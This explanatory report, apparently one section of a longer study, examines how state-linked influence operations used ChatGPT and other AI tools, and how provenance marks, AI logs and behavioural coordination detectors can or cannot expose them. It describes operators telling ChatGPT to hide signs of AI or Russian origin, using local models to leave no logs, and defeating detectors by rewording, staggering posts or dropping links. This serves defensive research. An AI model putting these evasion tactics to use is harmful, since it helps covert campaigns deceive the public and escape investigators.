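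But wealthy people also finance political media at a loss, so a commentator could reasonably have taken Grigoriann for an ideological patron. The bank records were more suspicious. RT's money came from shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, and made up nearly 90% of Tenet's deposits. The note on one $318,800 transfer described it as a purchase of iPhones. Viewers couldn't see these records, and the commentators probably couldn't either.

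Intermediaries can also work for several sponsors, or on several campaigns for one sponsor. Meta found that Doppelganger and an ANO Dialog network had outsourced work to the same contractor, and that the network in France and Spain was running the same ads at the same time as other known Russian operations. Meta compares such operations to markets where a sponsor can hire specialised suppliers for one part of the work.

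### Articles by a scholar who does not seem to exist

If an editor accepts its material, a sponsor can use a newspaper's audience and reputation without paying an influencer. In February 2026 OpenAI described an operation it called "No Bell". It had banned a ChatGPT account, probably based in Russia, whose user wrote long articles about African geopolitics and posts for Facebook Pages that posed as African news outlets. The user mostly wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted instructions in Russian, including detailed edits, and attributed them to a manager.

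The articles generally praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. One argued that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes told it to leave out em-dashes (the long dashes that many people associate with AI writing). In one article on a Ghanaian website, the dashes ChatGPT wrote had been removed, which left a sentence garbled.

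Many of the articles appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen and worked for the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies". OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline but no credible evidence that he existed. Norway's national research database and the university's library had no record of him. The photograph some websites used for Godsin also appeared on the old profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The photograph was probably genuine, so an origin check might have authenticated it despite the false name.

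South Africa's *Sunday Independent* was one of the newspapers that ran a Godsin article. If it had signed its pages with content credentials, for instance in a PDF edition, a reader who checked the credential would have learned that the newspaper had signed the page and that nobody had changed it since. If the newspaper's software had copied the byline into the manifest, the reader would also have seen Manuel Godsin named as the author. The signature would have been valid because the newspaper did publish that byline, but the byline seems to have been false.

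A credential would also have protected the article against claims that the page was a fake made to embarrass the paper, because a valid signature would have proved them wrong. A credential would have helped a reader who came across a spoofed copy of the newspaper, the kind Doppelganger has often used, but it would have given a reader of this article another reason to trust Godsin.

An AI-text detector might have done better, since the articles were long. If it had flagged one, an editor could have asked the author about it. But a flag could not have connected the article to Russia, and many honest contributors use ChatGPT to draft or polish their work. Looking up the author in a library catalogue would have raised a more useful question, and newspapers could have done that before publication or readers afterwards.

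The operation did badly on social media. One of its Facebook Pages had about 3,000 followers, and three new ones had almost none. OpenAI still placed it at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale, two categories above the Malaysian platform, because its articles appeared on mainstream news sites. Nobody has published figures on how many people read the articles.

OpenAI does not explain how the articles reached the editors or whether anyone paid for space. By Meta's account, the Iranian operators who posed as invented journalists to pitch stories had mostly failed. "No Bell" may have succeeded because some outlets are short of material and welcome free opinion pieces from someone with a doctorate, but that is a guess. Other outlets sell space, as the "pay-to-play" sites did in the Dmitriev campaign. A publisher that sells space knows that someone is paying, even if it does not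 know who is behind the order.

### A planted article as evidence

A second operation in OpenAI's report used both hired help and news sites. It defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentine police had arrested as an alleged cult leader. Users in several countries, probably including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, generated articles and comments supporting him. A hired operator ran the activity in Pakistan, with written instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account. The operator was also supposed to send daily progress reports. OpenAI does not name the client or accuse any government.

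Six Facebook Pages, typically with a few hundred followers each, posed as Argentine news outlets. Some of the operation's articles also appeared on regional Argentine news sites, but OpenAI could not determine how they got there. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Four, the same rating it gave "No Bell".

Rolling Stone's Argentine edition had published a critical article about Rudnev. The operation's accounts complained about it under the magazine's posts on music, and some of the comments linked to an apparent refutation published on several news sites. The refutation had the byline of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, but a Russian-speaking member of the operation had edited it with ChatGPT on 26 October 2025, the day before it was published. A credential from one of those sites would have confirmed the publication date and made the comments look better sourced.

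## If most operations now use AI, how much does provenance help?

The operations that placed articles on African and Argentine news sites both used ChatGPT to write or edit them. Using AI is now ordinary practice. Meta identified generative AI in every coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) network in its August 2026 report, and wrote that AI content had until recently been an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators.

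Provenance tools have more to detect when operations use AI. If an operator boosts a Reuters article, there is nothing to find in the article, but the account boosting it may have an AI-generated face. A watermark or content credential recording that AI made the face (an AI mark, for short) could expose the account.

Meta counted a network if it could identify any use of AI, even if only for profile photos, so most of what these networks published was not necessarily AI-generated. The count also covers only the networks that Meta caught.

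### Synthetic people

The strongest case for provenance comes from the Russian network behind the "International Burke Institute". Its operators invented analysts, investigative journalists and former government employees on Instagram. They used AI to make profile photos, videos of these nonexistent people speaking to the camera, and supporting material such as biographies and research articles. Someone who doubted a profile photo might have looked for a video of the person and been reassured by it. An AI mark on either the photo or the video would have confirmed their doubt.

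The mark is such good evidence here because it contradicts the account's claim that the face is its owner's. It shows that no camera recorded that face. The same is true of "Ani", the supposed young woman in Berlin who shared genuine news about Armenia.

Meta could still tell AI video from real footage by forensic analysis in most of the cases it reviewed, so its investigators may often not need a provenance mark, but ordinary viewers don't have forensic tools.

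An operator can keep a provenance check from flagging a fake persona's face by using a photograph of a real person. An Iranian network aimed at several African countries invented nurses, researchers and women's rights advocates. Its profile pictures were images of local people with activist symbols laid over them, and it used AI to make polished graphics for its posts. A provenance check would probably have flagged the graphics but not the faces, even though a real campaigner could easily have made the graphics the same way.

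### A thousand accounts that comment

The for-hire network in Israel relied on volume. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and the operators had spent only about $100 on ads. The main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists in several countries. The operators also ran clusters of automated accounts that used an AI company's model, through its API, to write comments suited to each post. The comments were meant to make the main accounts' posts look popular and so spread further. The operators called this setup "Mother-Child".

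A single comment is probably too short for a watermark detector, but if a network writes thousands of comments with one model, an investigator can test them together. Suppose each comment has 20 tokens and the green-list watermark described earlier makes 65% of them green, where chance would give half. One comment scores z ≈ 1.3, which is weak evidence. Five comments together score 3.0, which unmarked text would reach about once in 740 tries. Fifty score about 9.5, far beyond what chance would plausibly produce.

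This works only for someone who has the right company's key, and Meta does not name the company. To choose which comments to pool, the investigator must already suspect that certain accounts belong together. She should count a repeated phrase only once, because the same words produce the same green tokens every time. Meta's cases date mainly from the first half of 2026, before the EU's duty to mark AI text took effect, so many of these comments may have carried no watermark.

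### Honest accounts also use AI

Every network used AI, but an investigator also needs to know how many honest accounts use it in the same way. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an operation. The table shows how likely a marked account is to belong to one, for three kinds of mark. The shares are invented to show the arithmetic.

| What carries the AI mark | Share of operation's accounts | Share of honest accounts | Chance that a marked account belongs to the operation |
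|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 60% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Profile portrait | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| Videos of the supposed owner speaking | 30% | 0.01% | 75% |

A mark on the comments only doubles the chance that an account belongs to the operation, from 0.1% to 0.2%. A mark on the portrait multiplies the chance by about 30, which is enough to help decide which accounts to examine but not to accuse anyone. The videos are strong evidence, even though fewer of the operation's accounts have them, because honest people seldom post footage of an invented person and present it as themselves. If AI avatars become fashionable, that evidence will weaken too.

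Some honest people, such as dissidents who fear the police, also have good reasons to use a synthetic portrait. A platform that removed every account with an AI-generated face would remove them too.

Even an accurate, visible label can fail to help readers recognize an influence operation. In early 2026 OpenAI traced a Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, to accounts on several sites, including the art-sharing site Pixiv. Four of the five cartoons on one Pixiv account carried a notice that they were AI-generated. Readers could learn from the notice how the cartoons were made, but not that they were part of a campaign, since a hobbyist's AI drawings could carry the same notice.

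AI companies also have a version of this problem. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. Both the request and the provenance mark on the result look the same in either case.

### A real argument about electricity bills

One Chinese operation used AI to join a debate Americans were already having. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls it "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They asked ChatGPT in Chinese for English comments, written in the voices of ordinary Americans, that argued AI data centres were raising household electricity bills.

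The operators based some of their requests on a story in a genuine regional newspaper, asking for comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator buys guarantees of future power supply. Accounts on X then posted AI-made images and comments beside links to genuine news stories on the subject.

An AI mark on one of those images would have been correct, but it would not have distinguished an employee in China from an American who was angry about her electricity bill, had read the same newspaper, and had asked ChatGPT for the same comic. The news links would have passed any check. TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) noted in its headline that the campaign used "facts that happen to be true".

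OpenAI could tell the difference because it had the operators' prompts. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which explained how to build believable everyday personas on Facebook, maintain backup accounts and keep Facebook from noticing that the accounts were connected.

OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. The company needs data centres, so it has a stake in the subject. Its evidence concerns a handful of disguised accounts and is no reason to doubt the Americans who object to data centres under their own names.

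### Seven tweets from one prompt

Marking an operation's AI content should help a good deal if the content reaches people because AI made it. OpenAI has one small piece of evidence to the contrary, from an operation it called "Fish Food". A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, generated batches of English comments. Accounts on X and Telegram with no declared connection to Rybar then posted them.

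In one case the user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most-seen tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-seen had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI inferred that the number of followers probably mattered more than whether AI had written the tweet.

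The inference is reasonable but rests on six posts with no control group. All six were AI-written, so the comparison shows that AI authorship alone does not determine how many views a tweet gets. Testing whether it helps or hurts would require human-written tweets from the same accounts. Follower counts do not explain the whole gap in views. The larger account had roughly 730 times as many followers, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. X's ranking, reposts by other people, differences in the tweets' wording or bought views could account for the rest.

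The finding fits an observation made in 2024 by Ben Nimmo, who had published the Breakout Scale and was by then at OpenAI. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024), he said that AI let operators produce more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, which was finding a credible way to put the content in front of people.

AI may still make a tweet more convincing to those who see it, even if it does little for the tweet's reach. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how readily AI models help with propaganda, cites experiments in which AI-generated content shifted people's attitudes. If AI does make the tweet more convincing, marking it could be worthwhile even though the account's followers determined its audience.

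In this case, a provenance mark would be little help to an investigator choosing where to look first, because all six tweets would have carried the same mark, from the one that 57 people saw to the one with 150,000 views.

### What the AI company can look up

A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs of what each user asked for and what the model returned. These logs are also provenance records, although they are not attached to the content and only the company can read them. Once an account looks suspicious, investigators can search the internet for the text the model wrote for it. Stripping a file's metadata does not prevent this, and OpenAI recognised published articles even after someone had deleted their em-dashes. Thoroughly rewritten text would be harder to trace.

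Logs can also show connections between posts that marks cannot. A watermark would have linked each "Fish Food" tweet to OpenAI, as it would anything else posted from OpenAI's tools. The log linked all six tweets to one prompt. OpenAI also found four posts from another batch on four different Telegram channels, two of them quoting the other two. Readers may have thought the channels were responding to one another, but one user had generated all four texts.

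In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI used its logs to trace a few promotional posts to an invented institution. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users in Russia who generated posts for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn and told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. Most of the posts advertised the institute's website, which published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's models had not written the articles on the site. Investigators checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's supposed experts and found that the site had copied 34 of them. One was a study of migration policy published under the name of an Australian professor of food science.

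OpenAI did a simple provenance check, tracing each article to its original. An AI-text detector would have correctly classified the articles as human-written and so missed the problem.

One article even had the correct byline. Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University had written it for a Canadian think tank, and the Burke Institute posted it and listed her among its experts. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that she said she had no connection with the institute. It took a phone call to establish that the implied affiliation was false.

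OpenAI shared its findings with Meta, which removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. Together they had only about 400 followers, after about $6,400 in ad spending. The operation did better on Telegram, where its channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers each.

The institute denies that it is a front. It argues that the fact that third parties use or cite its work does not prove any "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose". This argument has some merit if the logs are the only evidence, because they show that people in Russia promoted the institute but not who owned it. OpenAI also found that a few real people in Israel had apparently represented the institute at conferences, and could not determine how they were connected to the operators. But Meta concluded from its own investigation that the network had created the institute.

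Platforms also send leads to AI companies. OpenAI began investigating "No Bell", the operation with the articles by Manuel Godsin, after a tip from Meta. A reliable watermark could make such exchanges more routine, because a platform with a suspicious account could use it to identify which AI company to ask, and this may be the most useful thing a watermark can do against operations like these.

### When operators use AI only for office work

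Some operators reveal themselves without using AI to write any propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian operation in Latin America. Its members mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The reports described work that nobody had previously linked to Russia.

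The operation ran a "Social Research Center", supposedly devoted to the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the centre had hired local people who apparently did not know about the Russian connection, and that much of what it published seemed to be their original research. That research would have carried no AI mark. The operators did use ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and to write scripts for audio recordings. A mark might have helped against the forged documents, but if a person read a script aloud, the recording would carry no mark of the AI that wrote the script.

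In the same month, OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation that used seven invented journalists to get nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found that planting stories in established media generally reached more people than fake social media accounts did.

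### Models that leave no log

Operators who run a model on their own computers leave no record with any AI company. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi shows how this limits investigators. In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning it, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag and memes online, but its models had not made them.

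The user's other reports described what Chinese officials call "cyber special operations". One claimed that 300 people in a single province worked on them, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The reports also named models that the teams had tried on their own machines, including the open-weight Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could confirm some of the activity from public posts but not the staffing or the models, and officials have reasons to exaggerate to their superiors. One unit's figures are unflattering enough to be credible. Of more than 50,000 posts it counted on Western platforms, fewer than 150, or about 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments.

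If the user had also written the reports on a local model, OpenAI probably would not have known any of this. The logs that expose operations come from operators who were careless or who preferred a better model to a private one. OpenAI noted the irony that the operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" used American AI to attack American AI, but could not explain why they did so.

Some of the tactics in the reports involved no AI. In one, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed them and circulated the pictures as though somebody else had put the posters up. A camera that signed its photographs would have given these pictures a valid credential, since they showed posters that were really there.

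OpenAI's logs also didn't help with a group of X accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data, because OpenAI's models had apparently written none of their posts. OpenAI used the accounts' behavior to link them to another Chinese operation, which it called "Tech and Tariffs". They reposted that operation's posts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours of each other. All the accounts quoting that tweet were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers.

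## How is coordination detected from behaviour?

A single coincidence, such as the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts quoting the same stranger's tweet within a few hours, is weak evidence of coordination. Chance becomes a poor explanation when such coincidences keep happening among the same accounts. Academic researchers have turned this reasoning into a calculation that anyone with enough public data can run.

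*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, divides detection methods into two kinds. Network methods compare accounts and look for groups that act alike. Machine-learning methods train a model to recognise suspicious behaviour, sometimes in one account at a time.

### Building a coordination network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the network method in a general form. They assume that authentic users act more or less independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. The method works like this:

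1. Choose a trace, which is a kind of action that coordinated accounts would probably repeat. Examples are sharing a link, retweeting a post, using hashtags in a certain order, or posting at a certain time. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
2. Build a profile of each account by listing the items it shared and how often it shared them.
3. Compute how similar each pair of profiles is.
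4. Keep only the most improbable ties. In three of their five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% or 1%.
5. Find clusters, meaning groups of accounts that the remaining ties connect, and have a person inspect them.

Two accounts can end up tied together without ever having followed or answered each other, which is useful against operators who avoid visible connections.

Other researchers have varied the steps. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) builds a separate network for each of five traces, including shared links, shared retweets and similar text, and leaves out traces that did little to identify the accounts behind an operation. Leonardo Nizzoli and colleagues applied the method to tweets about the 2019 British general election, a dataset that *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues,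 2026) describes as about 11 million tweets from 1.2 million users. Nizzoli's group compared only the most influential users, and scored how coordinated each cluster was instead of giving a yes or no. *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity* (2023) favours such a scale because it allows a finer description of each community.

Di Marco and colleagues used the same election data to reconstruct the paths of 49,331 tweets, and found that the coordinated accounts had no meaningful effect on how far they spread. On a separate collection of state-backed operations, they simulated how posts would spread from the operations' accounts. Some of these accounts were at least as well placed as the most central accounts in the retweet network, though a well-placed account doesn't necessarily persuade anyone.

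### Eight links in common

Suppose two accounts have each shared ten links, and eight of the links are the same. Write each profile as a row of numbers, one for every link in the data, with a 1 if the account shared the link and a 0 if it did not. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two rows together entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of the rows:

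cosine = 8 / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

A pair with only one link in common scores 1/10, or 0.1. Identical profiles score 1, and profiles with nothing in common score 0.

The weaker tie means little because it can easily arise by luck. If 1,000 accounts each pick ten links at random from the same 1,000, any two accounts have about a 10% chance of sharing at least one. There are about 500,000 pairs of accounts, so about 48,000 pairs would share a link by luck alone. The chance that a given pair shares eight or more is below one in 10,000 trillion, so no pair should reach 0.8 by luck.

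Real people do not pick links at random. A big news story reaches everyone at once, so unrelated accounts can share many of the same links. Popular retweets and busy times of day create similar overlap, and in their case studies of retweets and posting times, Pacheco and colleagues used TF-IDF, a formula that gives rare items more weight. A common version, applied to links, weights each link by the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared it. In the example, if half of the 1,000 accounts shared each of the eight links the pair has in common, and nobody else shared the other two on each list, the pair's score drops from 0.8 to 0.04. If instead nobody else shared the eight, and half of all accounts shared each of the others, the score rises above 0.99.

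Researchers have to judge how many ties to keep. A strict cut-off wrongly flags fewer accounts but misses more that are coordinating. Pacheco and colleagues chose strict settings, and suggested that future versions compare each tie with what would arise by chance in shuffled data. A cut-off at the top 1% always keeps some ties, even in data where nobody coordinated.

### Genuine and forged links count the same

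The calculation uses only which accounts shared which item. The score would be 0.8 whether the eight common links led to Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev or to forgeries on a spoofed news site. Curating genuine material therefore protects an operation from detection by a provenance check, but not by this calculation.

An influence operation that shares authentic content can be harder to detect when that content is popular. If the detection formula gives rarer links more weight, a widely shared Reuters article counts for almost nothing as evidence of coordination. An operation that promotes only the biggest stories therefore looks like everyone else who shares them, while one that keeps promoting little-read articles about a Russian official is easier to detect.

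The method also flags accounts regardless of which side they are on or whether they mean well. In tweets about the Hong Kong protests, Pacheco and colleagues found 315 accounts in three suspicious clusters, one supporting the protests and two opposing them. They also found clusters on both sides among accounts retweeting messages about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer group that disinformation campaigns had targeted. In one day's tweets before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster contained 404 accounts that posted in favour of stricter gun laws through an app called "Backfire Trump". One of the smallest was a pair of accounts promoting a list of candidates endorsed by an animal welfare group's political fund.

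Pacheco and colleagues state that their approach does not establish intent or authenticity. It also does not depend on the accounts being automated. When they ran a bot detector on the accounts from three case studies, most of the coordinated accounts in two of the studies had human-like scores, so a search for bots would have missed them.

Di Marco and colleagues call what they measured in Britain "coordinated behavior" rather than Meta's term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), because they could not tell from tweets alone whether the accounts were authentic. For researchers outside the platforms, finding a cluster is usually the start of an investigation.

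### How close in time?

Two accounts that post the same link a year apart are probably unrelated. Many methods therefore count an action as shared only if both accounts took it within a set time window. *Setting the clock* (2026) examines how the choice of window determines whether similar behaviour counts as coordination or coincidence.

Researchers have chosen very different time windows for detecting coordination. Fabio Giglietto and colleagues looked for Facebook Pages and other accounts that repeatedly posted the same links within a narrow window, a pattern they call coordinated link sharing. According to *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026), the group used it to find organised amplification in the Italian elections of 2018 and 2019, and later turned it into a procedure for keeping lists of coordinated accounts up to date. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating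 Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a search in the White Helmets case for accounts that retweeted the same tweet within 10 seconds of its appearance. Pacheco and colleagues used a 30-minute window to look for accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies together. They expected a full day to produce many false matches and a much shorter window to miss too many real ones.

An operator who knows the window can simply wait a little longer. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replaced the window with a weight that shrinks gradually. Each time two accounts take the same action, their tie grows by

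e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

Here Δt is the time between the two actions, n is the number of accounts that took the action, and β sets how quickly the evidence weakens as Δt grows. If β is 1 per hour and only two accounts ever shared a link, their tie grows by 0.98 if they shared it a minute apart and by 0.0025 if they shared it six hours apart. If 1,001 accounts shared the link, the tie between two that did so a minute apart grows by only 0.001, so it would take about a thousand such shares to match the 0.98.

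The model also keeps a separate layer of ties for each kind of action. The ties in each layer fade at their own rate, because people tend to retweet quickly but may take longer to reuse a hashtag. The model then searches for groups across all the layers together (a "multiplex" network). Iannucci and colleagues argue that this defeats dilution, in which operators take many irrelevant actions to bury the relevant ones. In a simulation where inauthentic accounts took turns posting, the model split the group in two when it used a single layer, but adding a second layer reunited it.

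One study compared 20 methods, including its own four-layer model and single layers of that model, on 26 labelled datasets of past operations. One of its main measures, weighted precision, is higher when the clusters containing an operation's accounts include few unrelated accounts, so that an analyst who samples a cluster is not misled. The four-layer model had the best average rank on this measure, 3.12. A simpler method, which matches accounts that mention the same people at about the same time, ranked 3.38 and did slightly better across all six measures taken together. The practical advantage of the four-layer model is that analysts don't have to guess in advance which action the operators will repeat. Methods that counted only shared retweets, for example, failed on Iranian campaigns.

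Shared links were a fairly weak signal in these datasets. The model's link layer ranked tenth of the 20 methods, and two older link-based methods ranked lower. Iannucci and colleagues attribute such failures to too little activity of the relevant kind. This is a problem for detecting operations that boost genuine articles, because a link may be all that the accounts have in common.

Another fault, which the model's inventors acknowledge, is that its clustering step puts every account into some group, including those of people who coordinated with nobody. A human analyst also has to distinguish malicious groups from grassroots ones.

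### Ninety-nine troll accounts on Reddit

Schneider and colleagues asked whether an account that belongs to an influence operation can be identified from its own behaviour, without comparing it to the other accounts involved. In April 2018 Reddit had named 944 accounts that it linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran influence operations. Most showed no activity when the researchers collected their data, and others had done too little to analyse, which left 99. The researchers compared these with 11,965 ordinary users from 15 forums on subjects such as news, politics and human rights. Together, the 12,064 accounts had made more than 38 million posts and comments between 2015 and 2018.

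The researchers treated each user's history as a sequence of decisions. At every step the user is in one of 12 situations, such as having just received a reply that disagrees with them. The user then takes one of six actions: start a new thread, comment on a thread's opening post, reply in agreement, reply in disagreement, reply neutrally, or wait for a reply. A user's "policy" is the probability of each action in each situation, 72 numbers in all. The researchers estimated the policies in three ways, from simple counting to GAIL, which trains a simulated user until a second model can no longer distinguish its decisions from the real user's. They trained a classifier on these numbers to separate trolls from ordinary users. For comparison, they trained another classifier on a numerical summary of what each user had written.

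They scored the classifiers with macro-F1. For trolls, precision is the share of accounts flagged as trolls that really are trolls, and recall is the share of all trolls that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for trolls and the F1 for ordinary users, so both groups count equally. If a classifier examines 99 trolls and 99 ordinary users, misses five trolls and wrongly flags five ordinary users, its precision and recall are 94/99 for both groups. Its macro-F1 is then 94.9%, which is also the median score of the best behavioural classifier.

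| Actions observed per user | Best behavioural classifier | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 91.4% | 74.2% |
| First 50 | 94.4% | 89.7% |
| Full history | 94.9% | 91.2% |

With a full history, behaviour beat text by 3.7 points, or about four fewer mistakes in each group of 99. The gap after three actions is far more useful because platforms want to stop accounts early. Schneider and colleagues found that trolls often began by starting several threads in quick succession, whereas newcomers usually begin by replying to other people. Simple counting did best on these short histories and came within a point of GAIL on full ones.

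Troll accounts also took 25.2% of their actions within a minute of the previous one, against 12.8% for ordinary users, and were more than three times as likely to go silent for over 72 hours. They were busiest between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which Schneider and colleagues read as an attempt to shape American discussions early in the day. It was also mid-afternoon in St Petersburg, so office hours would explain the pattern equally well.

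#### The trolls who behaved like everyone else

The 99 trolls fell into three clusters. Fifty of them mostly started threads, and 31 mostly commented on opening posts. The other 18 behaved most like ordinary users and waited for replies about as often. But they still started threads far more often (34.4% of their actions, against 4.9% for ordinary users) and seldom replied to anyone.

The classifiers consistently labelled three accused accounts as ordinary users. Replies made up 77.5% of one account's actions. The researchers read what the three had written and found no clear sign of state influence. Reddit may have accused these accounts wrongly, or it may have had evidence that outsiders lack, such as IP addresses or device identifiers. The researchers also suggest that an operator may have used them as personal or cover accounts.

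An operator can also hide by taking over an established account. The researchers simulated accounts that began with an ordinary user's behaviour and switched to a troll's. When a tenth of the history was ordinary, behaviour-based detection still scored higher than text-based detection, at 90.1% to 88.1%. When half of the history was ordinary, the two scored about the same, and the behavioural results varied more.

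#### How far the scores carry

In each run, the researchers matched the 99 trolls with 99 ordinary users whose histories were about as long, rather than using all 12,064 users. If a classifier had the same 5% error rate for both trolls and ordinary users across the full set, it would flag 94 trolls and about 600 ordinary users, so only about one flagged account in seven would be a troll. On Reddit as a whole, where trolls are much rarer than one in 122, the share would be far lower. Schneider and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to an analyst and combining behaviour with text.

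The study shows that behaviour identified people who wrote their own propaganda, but all the trolls worked for one organisation on one platform, and their activity ended in 2018, years before ChatGPT. Schneider and colleagues reasonably expect behaviour to matter more as AI text improves, though today's operators may have learned to reply to people more often. The labels came from Reddit, and if the company found these accounts partly through their odd behaviour, a classifier trained on behaviour would do well at finding them again. The behavioural model also used some text, because a language model had to judge whether each reply agreed or disagreed.

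### Does AI-written variation hide coordination?

An operator with a language model can easily give every account its own wording. Testing detectors against this is hard because researchers rarely know which accounts belong to an operation. They usually rely on accounts that platforms have removed, which are the ones platforms already knew how to find. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem in *TeleTwin* by inventing the operations themselves.

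Researchers collected about 1.07 million messages posted between March and August 2025 by 195 public Telegram channels, most of which covered the wars involving Israel, Gaza and Iran. They then added invented channels to their copy of the data, usually ten at a time, without posting anything to Telegram. In most versions, each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and four that pushed a made-up story. The researchers varied the wording, the timing, the number of channels and the use of links, and ran five detectors on the resulting data.

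The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the detector looks for | Where it works | Where it weakens or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts: perfect | Each channel rewords the post: 0.36–0.53 |
| The same link within an hour | Posts carry the campaign's link: perfect | No link: uninformative |
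| Posting in the same two minutes | Posts within five minutes: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
| Many of the same words | Reworded posts naming an invented organisation: 0.86–0.93 | Only five channels: 0.63 |
| Similar meaning, in English or Russian | Four campaign posts a day: 1.00 | One vague post a day: 0.87–0.94 |

Operators can easily reword their posts, publish them at different times and remove the link, and these changes defeated the first three detectors. Only the detector that compares meaning kept working. It detected a campaign even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

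The AUCs of 0.87 and 0.94 in the bottom right-hand entry make the detector look more useful than it is. When each channel posted one vague message a day, an analyst who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. Catching 80% of the campaign in the harder of these two cases meant flagging about 17% of the real channels. These false positives were mainly aggregators and outlets that repeat the same sources. The detector flagged 27% of the channels sympathetic to Iran and none of the Israeli ones, although only eight channels were Israeli.

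The perfect score for shared links is weak evidence about campaigns that use curated news. The tested campaign's link led to an invented address that no real channel had any reason to share. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test a campaign that promotes a Reuters article, whose link honest channels would also post. Even so, AI can reword the comment above the link, but an operator who wants to send readers to a particular article must still link to it.

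The second half of the study used a simulation, the "digital twin" of the paper's title. A language model played 100 of the real channels, and the invented ones joined them. All five detectors failed there, and the one that compares meaning scored only about 0.6. By that detector's measure, the simulated channels already resembled one another about 40 times as strongly as real channels do, so a campaign could not stand out. Simulated channels that picked up the campaign's story also looked like members of the campaign.

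A single model wrote the posts of all the simulated channels, which exaggerates the problem. Only the messages of 20 state-affiliated channels, which the twin replayed unchanged, were real. The twin's volume of posts about the conflict tracked the real rises and falls well, but on the first day of the war between Israel and Iran it roughly doubled, while the real volume rose more than tenfold. The result is best read as a warning that detectors based on meaning may become less effective if many honest people use similar models to write their posts.

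### What investigators inside a platform can see

The academic methods work with public posts. A platform's own investigators can also see which devices and internet addresses an account uses, the phone number it registered with, and how it pays for ads. This can help them link accounts that log in from the same phone, even if those accounts never post the same words.

Operators know this and try to avoid detection. The Iranian network that addressed Africans through invented nurses and researchers used clean devices and proxy servers. A Russian network registered its accounts with phone numbers from the countries where its invented people supposedly lived. Another Iranian network, aimed at Azerbaijan, kept spare accounts and gave each of its news brands separate operators and devices so that Meta could not easily trace one brand to another.

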